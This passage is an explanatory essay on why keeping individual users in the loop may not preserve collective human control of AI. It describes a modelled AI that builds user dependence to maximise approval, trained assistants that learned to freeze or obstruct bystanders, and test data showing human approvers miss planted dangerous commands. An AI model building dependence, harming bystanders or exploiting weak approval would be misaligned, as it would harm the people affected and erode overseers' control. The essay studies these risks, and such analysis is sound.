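# Why keeping the individual user in the loop may not preserve collective human control

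## Controlling an assistant and controlling a society's course

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write, summarise and carry out tasks for the people who use them. A common safeguard is to keep the *user in the loop*, which means that the AI proposes something and the user accepts, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. This gives individuals a good deal of control over their own affairs. AI researchers and lawyers have started to ask separately whether it also gives people collective control over where their society is heading. The concern is that millions of uses, each properly approved, could add up to a change that nobody proposed and that would be hard to undo.

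Suppose a town wants to put housing on an old freight yard beside its river. The council publishes a plan and invites comments. Ten thousand residents each ask the same AI assistant to draft one, then read the draft, change a line or two, approve it and send it. The planning office has a small staff and a legal deadline, so its officials have an assistant summarise the comments and draft the decision. They read that draft, correct it and approve it, and the building work starts.

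It is hard to say who chose the outcome, even though everyone involved can truthfully claim to have approved their own part. In law, the officials probably decided, because they signed the text. But they had not written it, and they had not read most of the comments it was about. The residents supplied those comments, but none of them saw the summary on which the decision rests. The assistant had no authority to decide anything, and nobody can identify a moment when it took any.

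Parts of this example are already real. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports that England's government has tested a prototype with three councils. It sorts and summarises householder planning applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. The aim is to cut an average case from eight weeks to four, and the minister responsible said the tools were not about replacing planners' judgement. These cases are loft conversions and extra bedrooms, where far less is at stake than in a town plan. The invented part is that both residents and officials use an assistant in the same large consultation.

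### Ten thousand users in ten thousand loops

We can assume the town has the best assistants anyone could ask for, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a faulty product. A *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions an AI system acts on. Each resident is a principal, and so is the planning office. An AI has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants, and every assistant in this town does. The assistants don't slant residents' comments toward the developer, and they give the officials an honest summary.

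The answers are also *oversight-preserving completions*, in which the AI does part or all of the task but leaves the user with the decision and the means to check it. A resident's draft comes with notes on which points are hers and which the assistant suggested. The officials' summary links every theme to the comments behind it.

Both ends involve *delegation*, which means letting an AI do work or make a judgement that a person otherwise would. The work belongs to a *societal function*, something a society relies on many people to do, like reviewing research, judging cases, informing voters or hiring. In the town, the function is telling the council what residents know and want, and weighing what they tell it.

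Human-in-the-loop systems existed long before chatbots. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes them as systems in which a human operator supervises an automated process and handles the exceptions. The operator's presence also means that someone would bear the consequences of a mistake. The paper questions whether putting an expert in the loop solves the problem of regulation. The town faces a further difficulty because each resident's loop contains only one comment, while an operator can watch the whole process they are responsible for.

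Intent alignment has a similar limit. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the broader claim that well-aligned individual systems can form a problematic collective. It is easier to see what could go wrong when an organisation has bad goals than in the case of the town, where officials want a decent decision and residents want a hearing.

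### What control requires

People who write about losing control of AI often don't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals are plausibly within reach and would not come about anyway. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

Under these qualifications, nobody controls a goal that breaks the laws of physics, and someone who hopes to win the lottery doesn't control whether they win, because luck is not a reliable method. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise either, because it happens whatever anyone does. Likewise, if the council meant to build on the yard no matter what anybody wrote, the town's residents had no control over the outcome with or without an assistant, so they had none to lose.

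Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system* it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a country or a loose community of researchers, and large entities contain smaller ones with goals of their own. They give four requirements for being in control.

1. The entity has to be able to set goals and to change them later. A job applicant who keeps failing can send more applications, or can drop the goal and retire early.
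2. Its system needs a working *control loop* that senses what is going on, decides what to do and acts, again and again. A thermostat and a heater make a simple one.
3. The system needs enough capacity to respond to whatever its surroundings throw at it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heater that fails in a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. What counts is the capacity that the system will actually use: a powerful heater that someone has capped to save fuel still leaves the room cold.
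4. Where parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must fit the goal of the whole well enough. They need not be identical. A delivery driver can dislike half of what the company wants so long as the parcels arrive.

*Individual control* is a person's ability to set goals for their own affairs and reliably achieve them, including through an assistant. *Collective control* is people's shared ability to set, achieve and revise goals for their society.

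The definition also has a formal version. Chin and colleagues write a function f(g, s) that takes a goal g and a system s, and returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. An entity is in control of g if it has at least one system available for which the answer is yes. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal and not another, even when the first is a step toward the second. For example, a resident can control whether her objection reaches the council without controlling whether the council acts on it.

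Some theorists would object that societies have no control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss one such view, on which outsiders can only "perturb" a political system and never steer it. They reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, are very close to what they themselves mean by control. A shepherd with a dog, for example, moves a flock without commanding each sheep. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't answer a softer version of the objection, which is that a town doesn't have one goal, since some residents want the houses and others want the yard left alone. Chin and colleagues allow that one can attribute a goal to a loose group from its behaviour, but concede that such attributions are rather subjective.

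A safer goal for the town is one that people on both sides of the housing question could share. They could agree that the decision should depend on what residents know and want, and that the town should be able to reopen it if it turns out badly. The town can have control in this sense even if residents disagree about the houses.

### The town at three scales

Chin and colleagues apply the four requirements at three scales: the individual, the coordinated group (from a small firm to the international system) and humanity. At each scale, they ask who controls which level of goal.

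Suppose a resident has seen the north end of the freight yard under water and decides to warn the council. She reads her assistant's draft and checks that it is right before sending it, so she is in the loop. The assistant acts to achieve her goal, as intent alignment requires, and it has probably increased her capacity. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could do this in American rulemaking, where agencies must accept written comments and respond to significant objections. It could help a layperson find the parts of the record that bear on her concern and frame her comment in terms the agency has to address. All four requirements hold for the resident, and much the same is true of each official who receives such messages.

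The town is a coordinated group, and its first problem is with sensing. Suppose 200 of the ten thousand residents have seen the yard flood. Writing unaided, they would have sent in about 200 comments about water, and an official might have noticed that people who live by the yard kept describing the same thing. But the assistant suggests drainage to everyone as a point worth considering, and 3,000 residents, including those 200, keep the sentence in. All of them approve it and mean it, but only one drainage comment in fifteen now comes from a witness. The summary accurately lists drainage as a concern in 30 per cent of comments, and the draft decision includes a standard drainage condition. Because the witnesses' comments no longer stand out, the town has become worse at finding out that its freight yard floods.

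A better summary would pick out the witnesses, and the links let officials open any comment. But with 3,000 comments under one heading and a deadline coming, the planning office will likely open only a few. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation that can handle one freedom-of-information request may lack the capacity to handle a thousand at once within the legal time limit.

The resident and the official also have different goals. The resident wants her warning in the file, and the official wants a lawful decision on time, with a response to every theme. Both succeed, but neither had the goal of weighing what residents know. In a cruder example from Chin and colleagues, a driver steals a company's truck and everything in it. The driver is in control but the company is not, which shows that a larger entity can lose control without any loss of control below it. The failure in the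 town is harder to spot because nobody has stolen anything.

They also describe a real group whose approvals failed. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. A generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. There was a mass boycott, and the chief executive lost his job. The case is only partly useful as evidence here because the approvals were careless. More diligent approvers might well have caught the slogan, whereas in the town example the problem remains even if each person is diligent.

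*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports on a study of council meetings in which 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that retrieves public comments on an issue and summarises them with citations. Afterwards, 46 per cent agreed that local government hears their voice, up from 28 per cent, but their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed. The sample was small, and the study measured impressions rather than actual influence. Still, it suggests that a good AI summary can make people feel better represented without persuading them that comments change anything.

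Control can also fail at a small scale while holding at a large one. A delivery company that loses one truck sends another, and a town that loses one resident's comment can still decide well. Chin and colleagues don't think control at every level is necessary or possible. The danger is when small-scale losses of control spread to the larger scale, as when an earthquake stops most of the company's drivers at once.

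On their account, humanity differs in kind from a coordinated group. It has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, and its goals emerge from culture, markets and the competition of ideas. Loss of control at this scale is often a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) treats this as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, with no sudden takeover. One town's consultation is not evidence of such a loss, though thousands of towns consulting in the same way would be closer to what the paper describes.

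The evidence is thinner at this largest scale. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on roughly 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. They infer that a small bias of this kind, compounded across a population over years, could change what people collectively want. The experiment supports the claim that a feed can shift its users' attitudes, but the compounding is their extrapolation.

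Researchers have had more success measuring how AI affects individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority figure and who appeared to use its scripts for personal decisions word for word. It focuses on individual empowerment because that is tractable. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how far assistants support their users' agency, for instance by asking clarifying questions. Even if the town's assistants did very well on both measures, the council still wouldn't know about the flooding.

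### The argument in premises

Stripped of the freight yard, the argument runs as follows.

1. An approval covers a single step: the text, summary or action in front of the person who approves it.
2. Some outcomes depend on the total of the steps, and no single step settles them.
3. Nobody approves the total, and nothing else reliably corrects it.
4. So the approvals can all be sound while collective control falls.

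Premise 2 is easiest to see when there is a threshold. Chin and colleagues write that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but sank with five. Similarly, the witnesses to the flood would still have stood out if only fifty residents had used the assistant. They don't stand out because ten thousand used it, though no particular resident's comment made the difference.

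Premise 3 needs its second half because many totals do no harm even though nobody approves them. Nobody approves the number of loaves a town eats in a week, but the town still gets its bread because bakers bake less when loaves are left on the shelf. A local newspaper, a court or the next election might similarly correct a consultation, and the argument fails wherever they do. It also weakens if residents see the total, which the invented town never showed them. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) presents an AI pipeline for community feedback that keeps human oversight and supports both leaders' analysis and the sharing of results with residents.

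The town as a whole plainly never approved the use of AI itself. Each resident chose an assistant for her own comment, and the planning office chose one for its own workload, but no one asked whether the town wanted a consultation with AI on both sides. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the first collective decision should be whether to use an AI system in a given setting at all. They distinguish collective control of AI from alignment on similar grounds, because collective control also depends on who takes part, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input influences the result.

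Two mechanisms support premise 1. Users can approve an action without seeing everything it involves, and an assistant that works well for its principal can reduce the influence of people it does not serve and whose approval nobody seeks. Scale supports premise 2. One model that answers millions of people can push their separate choices in the same direction, and delegations that are each harmless can together remove the human work that an institution depends on. Incentives support premise 3. People can each have good reasons to keep approving what few of them would choose together, so even a public that sees the combined result has trouble changing it.

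This argument shows that keeping individual users in the loop may not preserve collective control, but not that it cannot, because the premises allow for a society to add a way to inspect and revise the combined result of individual decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) studies much more extreme outcomes, but its argument that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment also applies here. People may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The paper treats control as a property of the wider arrangement of people, institutions and machines, and emphasizes whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, beyond having a nominal right to withdraw it. For the planning office, that would mean having staff who could still read and weigh the comments themselves, and enough time to do so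 before the deadline.

To show that the town has lost control, one would also have to compare this consultation with the one it would otherwise have held, and check whether word of the flooding would have reached the people who could move the houses. Public comment often failed to inform officials before anyone had an AI assistant, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* acknowledges this about the American process. An office that used to skim a few hundred letters and file the rest may do better with an honest summary of ten thousand.

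## What a user's approval decides and what it leaves out

When the resident who saw the freight yard flood sends her comment to the council, she finishes a five-stage process. She makes a request, the assistant works out what to propose, she sees the proposal, she accepts, edits or rejects it, and whatever she accepted takes effect. Approval is the fourth stage, so it comes after the assistant has already worked out what to propose.

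### One approved step, in order

Her short request specifies her goal of warning the council, but not what kind of warning to send, what evidence to include or who else might sign it.

The assistant decides what she left unspecified. It could draft a comment, help her prepare a speech for the next council meeting, ask whether she has dated photographs, or suggest that she find the neighbours who saw the same flood and write a joint letter. It drafts a comment, which is a sensible reading of her request.

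Nobody has measured how residents and assistants divide these choices, but there are figures for programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. On average, one prompt set off about ten actions. The figure was about 12 for people who knew their subject well and five for novices, so delegation isn't limited to beginners. The attributions are a model's judgements from reading transcripts. Programming is also unusual in that users can often test the result, whereas the resident can't test whether her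 comment would move an official.

She then sees the draft with notes on who supplied each point, which is more than many users see. In a longer task, a user may see only one command out of dozens, or a summary of work the agent has already done. Even her draft leaves out the speech and the joint letter, because the assistant never wrote them.

She can then accept, edit or reject the draft. Editing gives her the most control, since she can add anything she thinks of. If she rejects the draft, it isn't sent, and she usually gets another. Once she accepts, the comment goes into the council's file. Part of its effect comes later, when the officials' assistant counts it under drainage with 2,999 others, and nobody asks her to approve that step.

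So her approval decides whether this proposal, in this wording, takes effect. This is useful because it keeps out claims she thinks are false and means that a person takes responsibility for what the council receives.

### What the screen never asks her

When a user approves a proposal, she compares it with what happens if she says no. Suppose she gives sending nothing a value of 0, her own comment 3, and a joint letter from all 200 witnesses 8. She is right to approve the comment, because 3 is more than 0. She would still be right if the joint letter were worth 80. Careful approval protects her from proposals that are worse than sending nothing, but it doesn't show her whether a better option was available. The joint letter would also have helped the town most, because 200 signatures from people who saw the water would have been hard to overlook.

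In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a form of power that works by keeping options from being considered. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) includes it in a model of AI advice, where it reduces what a person can still guarantee before anyone contests a particular choice. In the town, nobody uses this power on purpose. The assistant has no stake in the yard and would have helped with a joint letter if she had asked, as a resident with some campaigning experience might well have done. But a user can't approve an option that neither she nor the assistant brings up.

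Her approval also leaves out other people, such as a witness whose account becomes harder to find among so many polished ones. And she can't see from the prompt how many people are doing the same thing, which matters to her decision and the town's. If she knew that 2,999 other comments would mention drainage, she might replace her general sentence with the date she saw the water. The number can change a lot while the prompt stays the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Someone who approved the same sort of step in January and in June was adding to a much larger total by June, but the prompt didn't show this.

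The largest question a user's approval leaves out is whether an AI should be doing the work at all. If an official rejects a draft decision, even ten times in a row, the assistant still reads the comments and writes the next draft. He could close the program and read the comments himself, but that would change how the whole office works, which is hardly his decision alone.

### Four versions of one consultation

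People who ask for human control of AI can mean different things. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 discussion threads from two new Reddit communities. In the community for people who run their own AI agents, control mostly meant permissions, limits and ways to undo mistakes. In the community about a social network for AI agents, it mostly meant trust, legitimacy and responsibility for what an agent posts. The threads cover barely a week, and a single analyst sorted the topics into themes, so the study is weak evidence about the wider public. Still, an approval button can provide permissions and limits much more easily than legitimacy.

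Individual and collective control are separate enough that the town could have either one without the other:

| | Collective control kept | Collective control lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual control kept** | Residents check their comments before sending them. Officials ask anyone who has seen the yard flood to say so, hear from 200 witnesses and move the houses. | Residents check their comments before sending them. Drainage comes up 3,000 times, the 200 witnesses don't stand out, and the town builds on ground that floods. |
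| **Individual control lost** | A hurried resident who wants the yard left alone sends a draft that supports the houses. Enough other people describe the flood for officials to find out about it, and the town decides well. | Assistants convince most residents that the yard never floods, and they write to the council accordingly. Officials sign a decision they haven't read, and nobody is in a position to correct it. |

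The example of the hurried resident is adapted from *Who's in Charge?*, in which someone who values a forest runs short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment, which then fails to express their position. The resident's approval was weak. In the top right cell, each approval is sound but their combined result is bad.

One way to tell these failures apart is to ask people to reread their comments. The hurried resident would take hers back, but the 3,000 who mentioned drainage would not, because each of them believes what she sent. Clearer drafts, fewer prompts and less flattering assistants would therefore help the hurried resident but do little for the town in the top right cell, which needs somebody who can see the comments together and act on what they find. Both failures can also happen at once, as in the bottom right cell, and then more careful reading may fix only one of them.

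The concern about collective control is strongest in the top right cell, since the problem with signing a page without reading it is already obvious. But weak approval is common, so it's worth knowing how often it happens.

### How carefully people approve

The best recent figures again come from programming. When Claude Code prompts users to approve a particular action, they do so 97 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts altogether.

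Most of the commands users are asked to approve are probably safe, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when a question seems worth their time. In a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

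The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering numbers about manual approval, since it was explaining why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default. In October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option for Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would otherwise go to the user. An automated check may well miss less than a tired person would, but it still reviews one action at a time, so it doesn't help the town in the top right cell.

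People who approve fewer of an agent's actions may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Among businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent of agents' actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones, where checking every step is least practical.

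### Approval that people later regret

People can also read every word of a proposal and still approve it for bad reasons, if the assistant has distorted what they believe or want. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. You can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to situational disempowerment.

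One Claude model filtered out conversations where the problem rarely arises, such as purely technical work. A stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95 per cent of the ratings that the researchers checked were within one level of a human's. That isn't a very demanding test with only four levels, so the rates below are best read as rough estimates.

Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs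 would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

Some of these users asked Claude to write a message to a partner or relative, approved and sent it, and later told Claude they regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Such signs of actual harm from AI-scripted actions appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, but this is probably an undercount because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

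The researchers also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or a script that wasn't really theirs. But users who had taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A thumbs up at the time is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will stand by what they approved.

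In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within riskier topics, so a shift toward those topics can't explain the whole increase. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it, as might people growing more comfortable telling a chatbot about their problems. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

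The study measured situational disempowerment in individuals because privacy restrictions limited it to single transcripts. It couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next or measure the combined effect of many people's conversations on a society. According to the study, gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so a society could score zero on the study's measure and still be gradually disempowered.

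### When trust grows with use

Oberman's model shows how a user's approval could weaken over time even if it starts out strong. The AI in the model can only give advice, which seems safe because the user can ignore it. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone. They have lost the habit of overruling the advice, though their goals haven't changed.

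The model calls the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice ε. In each round the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The AI earns a reward equal to the user's approval in each round. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. The dependence-building answer costs it some approval now, but a user who relies on it more will rate its later answers more highly.

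Oberman gives an example in which a dependence-building answer lowers approval by 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Each unit of ε adds one unit of approval to every later round, reliance doesn't fade, and the AI values approval 5 per cent less for each round of delay. In a session of 15 rounds, giving such an answer at the start raises approval in the 14 remaining rounds by a total worth about 0.097 to the AI, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, the total is about 0.102, which is more than the loss. So an AI that maximises approval never builds dependence in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. If the session has no limit, the same numbers lead the AI to keep building dependence until its advice directs about 47 per cent of what the person does.

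A safety check at launch misses this because ε starts low and the conversation raises it afterwards. Keeping the user in the loop doesn't prevent it either, because the AI gains the user's approval by building dependence. Oberman finds that limits set outside the conversation work better. A cap on influence that the AI can't change through conversation restricts how much more control the user can lose, and regular memory resets can remove the incentive to build dependence. Neither can undo the effects the advice has already had.

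All of this depends on reliance raising approval, as Oberman's model assumes. The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit that assumption, but another of its experiments supports it less. The researchers took a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, like those developers use to train assistants, and used it to pick among candidate answers. The share of disempowering answers changed little. Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who sees a suggested detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. It covers only one person and one adviser, so its guarantee is, in Oberman's words, "per-relationship, not systemic".

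### Granting perfect approval

The concern about collective control remains even when users' approval is as sound as it can be. Suppose that every user reads the whole proposal, understands it and has accurate beliefs about what it will do for her. She can freely refuse, trusts the assistant only as far as its record warrants, and would give the same answer a year later. She still doesn't know what everyone else is sending, so prompts and assistants that only prevented fatigue, flattery or excessive trust would not resolve the concern.

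## How an assistant that serves one person reduces other people's influence

An assistant can affect people who are never asked to approve its actions, even when its user's approval is sound. Suppose a manager asks her AI assistant to organise her week, and it proposes reserving the only large meeting room on several days. She checks each booking and approves it. Her colleagues now have less say over when they meet, and nobody consulted them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheduling assistant to illustrate bystander disempowerment, where a *bystander* is someone an assistant affects but doesn't serve. In the freight yard consultation, the 200 residents who saw the flood were bystanders to the assistants that put drainage into comments for 2,800 other people.

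### Measuring influence in bits

One way to measure such a loss is *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of a channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors pick up later. The unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss. If A is the person's action and S is the state that follows, the calculation uses the mutual information between them:

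I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is how uncertain you are about the later state before you know what the person did, and H(S | A) is how uncertain you are once you know. The difference is how much knowing the person's action reduces your uncertainty.

Suppose one of the manager's colleagues is equally likely to request the room for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If her day is taken, the booking system gives her the next free one. When the room is free all week, her four requests lead to four different days, so her influence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant books Monday and Wednesday for the manager, a request for Monday gets her Tuesday and a request for Wednesday gets her Thursday. Her four requests now lead to only two days, so her influence falls to 1 bit. If the assistant books Tuesday as well, she gets Thursday whatever she requests. Her influence is then 0 bits, even though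 she still gets a room and Thursday may suit her.

Influence can also fall while every outcome stays possible. If the system grants her request half the time and otherwise gives her one of the four days at random, she could still get any day, but her influence drops from 2 bits to about 0.45. A measure that only counts possible outcomes would show no loss. Yang and colleagues chose empowerment partly for this reason. The original definition of empowerment uses whichever way of choosing actions gives the highest value, whereas theirs uses the way people actually behave. Both definitions give the same values in the meeting room examples.

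Developers can already train assistants to increase their users' empowerment, and the assistant doesn't need to know what the user is trying to do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant trained this way. It suggests code only as far as a language model can predict what comes next, then stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a conventional assistant 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. The training objective includes the programmer using the assistant, but nobody else who works on the same code.

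Empowerment, measured in bits, is only a rough guide to control as Chin and colleagues define it, because the measure leaves out goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three steps to reach one of four goals. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven useless switches. With eight options at each step (seven switches, or doing nothing), she has 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment but can't reach any of the goals. A second robot disables the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she likes, which gives her only about 3.7 bits. So when someone's empowerment falls, it is worth checking whether she has lost influence over something she cares about.

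### When helping the user costs the bystander

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings, with the same user and the same bystander. One has learned to serve the user, and the other is a reference for comparison. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, giving later moments slightly less weight, and call the total J_B. The loss is then

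D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(learned assistant).

If D_B is above zero, the learned assistant disempowers the bystander. The definition doesn't mention anyone's intentions, so a well-meaning assistant can meet it.

Their theorem says when this will happen. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, once you count what follows from them. The paper calls these local tradeoffs. If the learned assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, the bystander loses out overall unless something else makes up for it. In symbols, δ_B is the least that each of these actions costs the bystander, and η is how many more of them the learned assistant takes over the run, with the same discount for later moments. The most the bystander can gain from all the other differences between the two assistants is ε_out. The theorem states that

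if η × δ_B > ε_out, then D_B > 0.

Suppose the manager's assistant makes the equivalent of four more such bookings than the reference would. If the colleague loses at least 0.5 bits from each booking and gains at most 1.5 bits from everything else the assistant does, she loses at least 2 bits from the bookings and ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off overall.

This result is close to simple arithmetic, since losses larger than gains produce a net loss. It doesn't show how often real assistants take such actions. But it helps locate the cause, because the outcome depends on how often the assistant trades one person's influence for another's, not on whether it has the opportunity. It also suggests that the user's approval is a weak check, because each of these actions gives her more influence and therefore good reason to approve it.

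### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid to measure how often an assistant that helps one person reduces another's influence. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each plan a route to a goal square, score a point for reaching it, and get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user by moving boxes.

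The researchers trained the assistant with two objectives. Under *empowerment maximisation*, its reward is the user's empowerment, and it has no information about anyone's goals. Under *goal inference*, its reward comes from helping the user reach the goal it infers. Neither objective gives any weight to the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, compared with an assistant that acts at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

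| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

On the same layouts, the objective made a large difference for the two stronger kinds of assistant but no significant difference for the two weaker kinds, so the layouts alone can't explain the losses. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. The researchers guess that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and so is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

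The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. With goal inference, the bystander's movements can interfere with the user reaching her goal, so the assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever it tried to move near her. With empowerment maximisation, the assistant estimates the user's influence by simulating futures in which everyone moves at random. This estimate already allows for a bystander who wanders about, so the assistant has less to gain by freezing one. This explanation is a hypothesis that the researchers didn't test separately. If it is right, the low figure of 27 per cent depends on a simplification in how the assistant estimates the future, and freezing might become worthwhile again for an assistant that predicted people's movements more accurately.

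The assistants also hindered the bystander in less obvious ways. Some that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the run. Others stood in a narrow gap the bystander needed to pass through. In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there.

In that last case, leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with a random one, which would eventually knock the box aside by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. At least some of the measured loss is therefore a failure to help, and people disagree about whether an assistant owes help to someone it doesn't serve.

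The rates are also weak evidence of how common the problem is outside the grids. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap her, so something usually has to move before she can get anywhere. The researchers measured influence only three steps ahead. Their bystanders never adapt, whereas a colleague who kept losing the meeting room would complain to the manager or start booking earlier. The experiment does show that an assistant can learn to reduce a bystander's influence without being told to, and that this happens in many computer-generated layouts.

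Giving the bystander some weight in the assistant's objective solves only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues tested 110 other layouts, in which a player has to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. An assistant trained to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer, so a user who could choose between the two assistants would do better with the one that ignores the bystander.

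Equal weights also have to be justified. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an alternative that gives more weight to people with little power. As the number of bystanders grows, the assistant needs to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic even in one office.

### When everyone is a bystander

Each grid has one assistant and one bystander. As assistants spread, most people will use their own and be bystanders to everyone else's. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what could happen.

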